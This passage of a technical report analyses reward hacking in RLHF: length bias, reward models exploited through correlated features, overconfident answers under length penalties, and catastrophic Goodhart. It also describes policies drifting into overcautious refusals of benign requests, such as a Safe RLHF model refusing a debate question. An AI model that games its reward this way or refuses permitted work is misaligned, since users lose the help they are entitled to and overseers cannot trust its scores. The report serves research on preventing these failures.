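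In their experiments, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To separate length from everything else, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored the content of the answer completely:

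$$r_{\text{len}}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target length, so the reward is highest when the answer is $L$ tokens long.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average tokens, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
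| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length accounted for 98 percent of the reward gain on WebGPT and 73 percent on RLCD. The researchers suggest the share was lower on Stack because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length. Grouping answers by length to calculate these shares probably overstates the problem somewhat, since a longer answer may contain more useful facts and this method counts all of that benefit as an effect of length.

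The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The judges, OpenAI models simulating human annotators, may have favored long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because longer answers sometimes won less often. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Without the KL penalty, that policy's answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53 percent. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the reference model would seldom write, so the policy lengthens its answers by adding description. If so, training for length can improve answers a little, and the learned reward models added hardly anything beyond that.

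These results come from 2023 and from small models, but the bias has persisted. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) describes reward models that often confuse verbosity with quality. However, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports from preliminary experiments that some combinations of model and dataset don't show the bias.

### Removing length from the reward model

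Singhal and colleagues tried several simple ways to limit length. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but made almost no difference on Stack or RLCD. When they subtracted points for length, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. They also balanced the comparison data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and that the judges preferred to those from standard training 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD the scores remained almost as strongly correlated with length as before.

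Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead changed the reward model. The last layer of an ordinary reward model combines a long list of numbers, called features, into one score. ODIN has two such layers, called heads, which take the same features as input. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training minimizes three losses together.

The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum $r_Q + r_L$, so the two heads together have to explain the annotators' choices. The second separates their roles:

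$$\big|\rho(r_Q, n)\big| - \rho(r_L, n)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows it perfectly. The third loss, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads' weights toward being perpendicular, so that they draw on different combinations of features. Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the second and third losses, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weights to rule that out. Once the reward model is ready, they discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

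In tests of ODIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 22,000 comparisons, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. When GPT-4 compared policies whose answers had the same average length, those trained with ODIN scored higher at every length from 210 tokens up. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to those of policies trained with a length penalty.

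ODIN still tended to score longer answers higher, even though the correlation between its scores and length was near zero. When annotators had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model scored that answer higher 39.3 percent of the time and ODIN did so 45.4 percent of the time, both below the 50 percent expected by chance. These and the other published accuracies imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary model, while annotators preferred the longer answer in 66 percent. The correlation can be near zero despite this tendency because the second loss measures it across answers to many prompts, whereas each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

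*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar discrepancy in a different correction, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and in several cases the direction reversed, so shorter answers scored higher. The within-prompt correlation matters more because reinforcement learning mostly exploits differences between answers to the same prompt.

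Later tests of ODIN have been less favorable. Bu and colleagues trained it on WebGPT, where accuracy dropped from 62.2 to 57.9 percent. It made fewer mistakes on pairs where the longer answer had lost, but its error rate where the longer answer had won rose from 19 to 45 percent. When GPT-4o compared the policies after reinforcement learning, it preferred ODIN's answers 28 percent of the time and an ordinary policy's 31 percent. ODIN's answers were about a fifth shorter (206 tokens against 261), so a near tie is a reasonable result for a reader who values brevity. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this result is hard to compare with the original finding, because Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step instead of at the same length. Kim, Oh and Lee measured a lower win rate for ODIN than for ordinary training on a 3-billion-parameter model, but their ODIN policy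 was worse than the model they started from, so the run may have failed.

Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. A request to explain something to a five-year-old calls for more words than a question about what makes garlic taste hot. Their version keeps the length head and adds a third head that uses the prompt to set how much length should count. With this addition, accuracy rose to 63.2 percent. The resulting policy used 228 tokens per answer, and GPT-4o preferred it to the ordinary one by 37 percent to 28 percent.

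### Charging for every token

A simpler approach leaves the reward model alone and subtracts points for length during reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues studied what else changes when a policy trains against such a penalty. They used the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,\frac{n}{100}$$

with $k$ set to 0, 4 or 8, so that a 200-token answer lost 0, 8 or 16 points. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt (here four) and training favors those that score above the group's average. Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty, and the researchers repeated each setting with four random seeds.

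They then gave the policies two knowledge tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the policy only has to give a letter. On TriviaQA, the policy answered trivia questions in its own words and stated the probability that its answer was right. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Before training | $k=0$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194–212] | 188 [181–195] | 170 [161–179] |
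| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59–0.62] | 0.61 [0.59–0.63] | 0.62 [0.60–0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53–0.58] | 0.52 [0.47–0.57] | 0.41 [0.29–0.52] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78–0.82] | 0.82 [0.80–0.83] | 0.84 [0.82–0.85] |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71–0.74] | 0.71 [0.67–0.74] | 0.65 [0.62–0.69] |

The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, stated confidence would be no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

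The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at the highest setting the policy was 84 percent confident on average and right only 41 percent of the time. Most of the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the fall in accuracy, since stated confidence rose by only four points. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so ordinary reinforcement learning didn't cause the wider gap. The policy's tendency to change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" showed no clear trend.

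Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for this pattern, in which the trained model responds to the correction of one bias in the reward by exploiting another feature. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect it. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, while reward models tend to score confident statements higher. They didn't check whether the Skywork model's scores caused the change in these runs. The explanation accounts for the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because sounding sure doesn't by itself make an answer wrong.

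The effect also depends on the size of the penalty. At $k=4$, answers were about as long as before training, so the penalty had roughly cancelled the lengthening from reinforcement learning, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise. The clear harm came at $k=8$, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Even there, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of harm but not how often it does.

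The researchers didn't measure refusals either, but they describe work by Miao and others, who applied the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's ratings of the answers still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was overcautious refusal. Miao and others showed this fault only through examples and didn't compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

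### What length may do to the cost score

A refusal is short and usually has a low cost score, so a length penalty and a harm constraint could both push a policy toward refusals. This is a conjecture, because a limited search found no measurements of answer length in training runs with a harm constraint.

In principle, the cost term could favor either longer or shorter answers. In the ibuprofen example, suppose that a warning to consult a pharmacist adds 0.2 to the reward and subtracts 0.3 from the cost, so it improves the combined score $r - \lambda c$ at every value of the multiplier. A sentence giving the maximum dose might add 0.5 to the reward but also 0.4 to the cost, so it lowers the combined score once the multiplier exceeds 1.25. As the multiplier rises, the policy would drop the dose and keep the warnings, and the average length might hardly change. At an even higher multiplier,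 the policy would switch to refusing, and answers would suddenly become much shorter.

Dai and colleagues' training method does little to discourage such warnings. The reward and cost models each score the complete answer once, at its last token, so neither adds a separate penalty for each extra word. The KL penalty applies at each token, but it should be small for stock warnings that the reference model would probably have written too.

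The closest measurement comes from Singhal and colleagues, who also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Among answers to the same prompt, its score had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, so shorter answers tended to be scored as safer. Training a policy on that score alone didn't make its answers longer, although they eventually "started to look strange". The researchers point out that refusals are both short and harmless. If a cost model has the same bias toward short answers, it would partly offset the reward model's bias toward long ones, at least when the multiplier is moderate. But a single correlation can't show whether warnings also lower the cost, because short refusals could hide that effect.

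If the two biases do offset each other, correcting only the one in the reward could lead to more refusals. Take the earlier invented scores for the ibuprofen question, and suppose a length correction takes 2 points off the reward of the long, vague answer, 1 point off the full answer and nothing off the refusal:

| Answer | Corrected reward | Cost | Wins when $\lambda$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.0 | +1.5 | below 1 |
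| Long but vague | 1.0 | −0.5 | between 1 and about 1.3 |
| Refusing | −1.0 | −2.0 | above about 1.3 |

After the correction, the full answer scores highest up to a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.5, but the refusal scores highest from about 1.3 instead of 2.7. Whether the correction helps depends on the value at which the multiplier settles.

Some evidence suggests that a preference for length can hold back refusals. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and others reweighted a reward model's training pairs to improve its results on a benchmark, giving less weight to pairs in which a long, compliant answer had beaten a short refusal. Accuracy on one part of the benchmark then fell by 44 percentage points, apparently because the reward model had begun to favor short refusals of benign requests. Nobody trained a policy on that reward model, so the effect on a policy's answers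 is unknown.

Developers could also limit length directly. *LACONIC* (2026) uses an adjusting multiplier to keep the average answer within a token budget, which lets hard problems use more tokens than easy ones. *L3Ms* (2024) sets both a lower and an upper limit, and in its length experiments the average answer stayed within them with almost no loss in how well the model predicted the task's text. Neither set of length experiments addressed harm. Adding a length limit to a harm constraint wouldn't necessarily prevent evasion, because a policy could meet a budget on average length by mixing short refusals with long, padded answers. Researchers testing the conjecture would therefore need to track the lengths of refusals and other answers separately as the multiplier changes.

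## What does a constraint hold fixed, and what does it leave free?

The constraint determines the value at which the multiplier settles. True harm can still rise or fall while the average cost score stays exactly at its limit, depending on how harm is related to the reward and cost scores.

A small model makes this relationship explicit. The calculation is this report's own, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. It uses the standard formula from earlier, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$. Liu and colleagues' survey gives the single-reward version, and Chittepu and colleagues prove the version with a cost score.

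### A model with two scores and one true harm

Suppose that the reward score $r$, the cost score $c$ and the true harm $h$ of the reference model's answers together follow a bell curve (a multivariate Gaussian distribution). Multiplying such a curve by the exponential of $r - \lambda c$ moves it without changing its shape, just as in the earlier calculation of answer length. The average of any quantity $g$ in the model shifts by

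$$\Delta g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,r) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,c)}{\beta}$$

The covariance of two quantities measures how strongly they rise and fall together. A quantity can therefore shift without appearing in either score if it is correlated with one of them. Lamparth and colleagues used a similar Gaussian model to show that a policy can keep drifting along a feature after a correction has removed it from the reward, because correlated features remain. Neither their model nor the calculation here is intended as an empirical model of RLHF.

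Now require the average cost score to fall by exactly $k$ from its level under the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write their safety constraints this way, as a margin of improvement over the reference model, and point out that this is equivalent to setting a threshold. Putting $\Delta c = -k$ into the formula gives the multiplier:

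$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c) + \beta k}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The part with $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)$ cancels the rise in cost that comes from seeking reward, and the part with $\beta k$ produces the required fall. (If seeking reward already lowers the cost by more than $k$, the formula gives a negative number. The multiplier then stays at zero and the constraint has no effect.)

With this multiplier, true harm shifts by

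$$\Delta h = \frac{P}{\beta} - b\,k, \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}, \qquad P = \mathrm{Cov}(h,r) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,c)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The slope $b$ is how much true harm falls, on average, when the cost score falls by one point. The product $bk$ is therefore the benefit the constraint was meant to deliver. It doesn't depend on $\beta$, so it stays the same however hard we train the policy.

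$P$ is the covariance between true harm and the reward score among answers with the same cost score. It is positive if the higher-reward answers in this group tend to be more harmful. For example, a reward model might give a higher score to a confident answer about ibuprofen that doesn't mention kidney disease, while the cost model doesn't penalize the missing warning. The constraint can't remove this harm, because the cost score doesn't reflect it. Because $P$ is divided by $\beta$, this harm grows as the KL penalty weakens.

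The reward score can be split into a part that is predictable from the cost score and a part that isn't. Under the constraint, the policy moves exactly $k$ along the cost score, whatever the value of $\beta$. But it optimizes the unpredictable part of the reward with strength $1/\beta$, limited only by the KL penalty.

$P$ can also be negative. People who compare answers for helpfulness may mark down answers with dangerous mistakes that the cost model misses. In that case, increasing reward reduces harm even when the cost model's score is held fixed. Developers could estimate the sign of $P$ before training by collecting careful harm judgements on a sample of the reference model's answers.

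### The same constraint with a weaker KL penalty

Suppose all three quantities have a variance of 1, so that shifts are in standard deviations, and let $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c) = 0.5$, $\mathrm{Cov}(h,c) = 0.8$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(h,r) = 0.5$. The cost score is a fairly good guide to harm, and answers with higher rewards tend to be somewhat more harmful. These numbers give $b = 0.8$ and $P = 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so the cost score accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 covariance between reward and harm. The constraint requires the average cost to fall by $k = 1$.

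| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Method | $\lambda$ | Reward score | Cost score | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No constraint | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | Constraint | 1.5 | +0.25 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | No constraint | 0 | +10.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| 0.1 | Constraint | 0.6 | +7.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 | Fixed weighting | 1.5 | +2.5 | −10.0 | −7.0 |

At $\beta = 1$, the constraint works as intended and harm falls by 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy meets the constraint just as exactly, but harm rises by 0.2. The break-even point is $\beta = P/(bk) = 0.125$. Both policies have the same average cost score, so monitoring that score alone would not reveal the difference in harm.

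Even so, the constraint removes most of the harm caused by optimizing reward. Without it, harm would rise by 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Cancelling the rise in cost removes 4 of those 5 points, and the required fall in cost removes another 0.8. With a still weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, harm would rise by 50 without the constraint and by 9.2 with it.

A tighter limit could offset the leak at $\beta = 0.1$, where requiring the cost to fall by 1.25 standard deviations instead of 1 would be enough to keep harm constant. But at $\beta = 0.01$, the cost would have to fall by 12.5 standard deviations, far beyond any answer the cost model could have been trained on.

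Implementation details can also change the result. Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by $1+\lambda$, which is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $1+\lambda$. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ then settles at about 0.67, so the effective $\beta$ is about 0.17. Harm falls by 0.2 instead of rising by 0.2, and the break-even value of the original $\beta$ drops to about 0.077. The division therefore limits the leak by strengthening the KL penalty, but doesn't stop it.

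### Why the larger fall in harm is misleading

The last row of the table seems to favor fixed weighting. A weight of 1.5 exactly satisfies the constraint at $\beta = 1$. If a developer keeps that weight and weakens the KL penalty to $\beta = 0.1$, the cost score falls by 10 and harm falls by 7, whereas harm rises by 0.2 under the constraint.

But that fall depends on the slope $b$ holding at any distance. Practically no reference answers score ten standard deviations below the average, so there is almost no data to show whether a lower cost score still means less harm there. A policy pushed that far would more likely be exploiting the cost model, for instance with refusals or reassuring stock phrases.

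The extra pressure can also make answers less helpful. We can add true helpfulness to the model, with a covariance of 0.6 with the reward score and 0.5 with the cost score. The covariance with the cost score is positive because more substantive answers tend to look riskier. At $\beta = 0.1$, true helpfulness rises by 3 under the constraint but falls by 1.5 under the fixed weight, although the reward score rises in both cases. The constraint avoids this loss because its multiplier drops from 1.5 to 0.6 as the KL penalty weakens, so the policy stops lowering the average cost score once it has fallen by 1.

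However, a constraint isn't always better for helpfulness. At $\beta = 1$ it lowers helpfulness by 0.15, because the policy gains little from optimizing reward and still has to lower its cost by a full standard deviation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed weight of 0.6 would do as well as the constraint if the developer knew that weight in advance.

### What a bell curve leaves out

The Gaussian model's main simplification is that the relationships between the scores and the true values never change. With a single score, true quality would keep changing in proportion to the distance from the reference model, whereas the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted level off and then fall. The harm in the Gaussian example comes only from correlations already present among the reference model's ordinary answers, not from new kinds of answers on which the scores fail.

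A policy can also collapse onto a rare template more suddenly than the model predicts. A bell curve keeps its spread as it moves, but real answers are separate pieces of text, and one of them can take most of the probability. Suppose the reference model gives a stock answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer's combined score is 1 point higher than every other answer's. At $\beta = 1$ the policy gives it 0.03 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor $\exp(1/\beta)$ is about 22,000, and the policy gives it 69 percent of the time.

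Such a collapse also affects the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues show that raising $\lambda$ lowers the average cost at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(c)/\beta$, where $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ is the variance in cost among the policy's own answers to a given prompt, averaged over prompts. In the Gaussian model this rate never changes. But a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has almost no variance in cost, so raising the multiplier a little barely changes the average cost. If that average is still over the limit, the multiplier may have to rise a long way before the policy switches to another kind of answer.

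### When rare answers have enormous scores

In the Gaussian model, large gains in reward require a large drift from the reference model. Raising the average of a unit-variance score by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this requirement disappears when the score has a heavy tail, meaning that its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

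Their proof constructs a policy that behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. To raise the average by about $a$ points, it gives answers that score above some high value $t$ with probability $a/t$. Write $q(t)$ for the probability that the reference model gives such an answer. The KL divergence is then at most about

$$\frac{a}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q(t)}$$

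With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. For example, if the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, the reference model scores above $10{,}000$ once in a trillion answers. A policy that does so once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.02.

If the enormous scores come from errors in the reward model, true quality hardly changes, since 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them.

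A limit on average cost would do little to prevent this. Even if each of those rare answers had a cost 5 points above the average, they would raise the average by only 0.005, and the multiplier would hardly change. A heavy tail in the cost score would be worse, because the policy could use it to satisfy the constraint. One answer in a thousand with a cost 1,000 points below the average would lower the average by one point, while the other 999 answers stayed as harmful as before.

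Current evidence suggests this is not the usual situation. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Huang and colleagues used the Peking group's released cost model to score a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the scores appeared to be bounded. A sample can't rule out very rare extremes, though, and neither team tested the much larger models in use today.

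Light-tailed reward model error is not enough to guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that true quality is light-tailed and unbounded. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate the independence condition.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model's errors depend on true quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes no error on very good or very bad answers, but on middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the answers with the very highest scores are middling ones with large positive errors, because an error of 6 points is much more common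 than a true quality of 6. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore returns the average true quality to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

### When neither score covers something people care about

The cost score in the Gaussian example measures harm, though imperfectly. Some qualities of an answer may affect neither the cost score nor the reward score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an objective omits something valuable and the optimizer must divide limited resources.

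In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources keep the attributes from all increasing forever. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the machine increases that objective as far as it can. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, since otherwise the machine could lower it further to raise an attribute in the objective.

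Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5 units, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system gives about 7.1 units to each of those two and none to the others, for a total of 14.1. If it started with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, the total would rise from 16 at first and then fall to 14.1.

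The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level under two conditions. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Second, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad (formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact). Diminishing returns help satisfy the second condition, because each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less to the person while the losses elsewhere still count.

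Adding a cost score to a reward score makes the objective less incomplete and should help with the harms that the cost score covers. But at the final multiplier, $r - \lambda c$ is still one fixed objective that omits whatever neither model measures. Answer length and reader attention are limited, so warnings and confident advice can displace an honest statement of uncertainty if including it improves neither score. The theorem doesn't fully apply, because it assumes that the machine optimizes its objective to the limit, and a KL penalty prevents that. There may also be a limit to how bad a single answer can get.

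Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, since any gain in the objective is then a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages every change in the policy's answers, good or bad, instead of protecting particular attributes. The person can also keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. The proof that this works assumes that the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, and that it sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so raises the objective. In fine-tuning, that would mean collecting new judgements on the policy's latest answers before the policy drifts far from the answers already judged.

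## Does an adjusting multiplier exploit the scores less than a fixed weight?

If training reached the ideal solution, an adjusting multiplier and a well-chosen fixed weight would produce the same policy. But developers don't know the right weight in advance, and real training takes many noisy steps and stops short of that solution. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adjusts the multiplier during training, and compared it with seven fixed weights.

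### One step of the training loop

Each step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them. Dai and colleagues then charge each answer for drifting from the reference model, and they split the charge equally between the two scores. With $\ell$ for the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the adjusted scores are

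$$\hat r = r - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell, \qquad \hat c = c + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell$$

PPO updates the policy to increase $(\hat r - \lambda \hat c)/(1+\lambda)$, and in this expression the two halves of the charge recombine:

$$\frac{\hat r - \lambda \hat c}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell$$

(PPO limits the size of the reward and cost updates separately, so real updates follow this only approximately.) Multiplying everything by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best, and it puts the objective in the usual form:

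$$r - \lambda c - \frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}\,\ell$$

The KL coefficient in these terms is $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which rises and falls with the multiplier. Dai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in all three rounds of training, which gives these values:

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Share of weight on reward | Share of weight on cost | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
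| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.055 |

A falling multiplier therefore weakens both the pressure to reduce cost and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As the multiplier drops from 1 toward 0, the KL coefficient halves, so reward counts about twice as much relative to the KL penalty. Once a policy comfortably meets its constraint, training pushes it less to sound harmless and more to exploit the reward model, for instance by writing longer answers.

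Dai and colleagues add a supervised loss on ordinary instruction-following examples, which also holds the policy near its starting point, but they cut its weight from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third. They also start each round with the previous round's policy as the new reference model, so the KL penalty limits drift within a round but not across all three.

After the policy update comes the multiplier update. The cost of a single batch is noisy, so the researchers keep a moving average $\bar c$ of recent cost scores and compare it with the threshold $\tau$:

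$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k - \tau)$$

Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, so the policy always gains something from a lower cost score, however far below the limit the average already is. It also makes the multiplier rise faster than it falls, because the size of each change depends on $\lambda_k$ itself. With the first round's step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ and starting value of 1, the multiplier doubles in about 11 steps if the average cost stays 5 points over the limit. If the average stays 5 points under, the multiplier takes 20 steps to halve and about 40 more to halve again.

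### Results from October 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, they judged 2.45 percent harmful.

The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare answers from different models, and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness according to people, and 245 points higher according to GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead means winning about 89 percent of comparisons. On harmlessness, the final model gained 238 points according to people and 268 according to GPT-4.

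People judged these answers, so the gains can't come only from exploiting the reward and cost models. But the results give little evidence about the adjusting multiplier in particular, because between rounds Dai and colleagues also collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, changed the threshold and added prompts written to attack the latest policy.

The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and the attack prompts, so they are a poor test of whether the model had become evasive on harmless questions. One published example suggests that it might have. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed some, but the final model refused because restriction "goes against every principle of equitable and quality education". Dai and colleagues count the first answer as a successful attack, though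 a teacher preparing a classroom debate might prefer it to the refusal.

### Seven fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies on $r - \nu c$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

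In the idealized problem, a fixed weight set to the right value should do as well as Safe RLHF's adjusting multiplier. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from finding a better weight than the seven fixed ones tested, from the path it takes during training, or from differences in the set-up.

The list has wide gaps, including a fiftyfold jump from 0.01 to 0.5. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) found a best weight within that gap. The experiments fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of answers, without reinforcement learning. With a threshold of zero, the best weight was 0.4, which gave an average cost of −0.58 and an average reward of 4.26. A weight of 1 lowered the cost to −9.47 and the reward to 2.90. The right weight depends on the starting model, the scores and the KL coefficient, so 0.4 may not have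 been the best for Alpaca-7B. But the example shows how much reward a developer can lose by setting the weight too high.

The set-up may also have put the high fixed weights at a disadvantage. The formula for fixed weighting doesn't divide by $1+\nu$. If Dai and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in those runs, then at a weight of 10, a one-point difference in cost would change the ideal policy's log-odds by 100. In Safe RLHF, with a multiplier of 10, it would change them by only about 18. Raising the fixed weight would then have let the policy drift further from the reference model, as well as shifting its objective toward cost. The two formulas agree at a weight of 1, so this difference can't explain why the run with that weight also lost to Safe RLHF.

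A more basic limit is that the comparison reports how good the trained policies were, not how their true helpfulness and harm changed as training continued. A fixed weight could have done worse because it gave the wrong balance from the start, or because its policy spent longer exploiting one of the scores. Telling these explanations apart would require training both kinds of policy well past their best point and having independent judges score them along the way.

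### Finding the weight, and overshooting it

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) includes a toy problem that illustrates the case for each approach. The policy chooses between two answers. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. To keep the average cost at or below zero, the policy can give the first answer at most 30 percent of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly that often, so the reference model is the best policy.

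A fixed weight of 1 gives this solution immediately, because the two combined scores are then equal and training doesn't move the policy. But the weight has to be nearly exact. With the KL coefficient of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used, the policy would give the first answer 76 percent of the time at a weight of 0.9 and about 5 percent of the time at 1.1. An adjusting multiplier should correct such errors, but in this example the standard updates oscillated without settling.

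The cause is a delay between the two updates. The multiplier keeps rising while the average cost is over the limit, so it is at its highest when the average reaches the limit. The policy then continues to lower its cost until the multiplier has had time to fall. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) had described the same oscillation and overshoot in safe reinforcement learning, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In control engineering terms, the usual update is integral control, which responds to accumulated error. Stooke et al. added terms that respond to the current error and to how fast it is changing.

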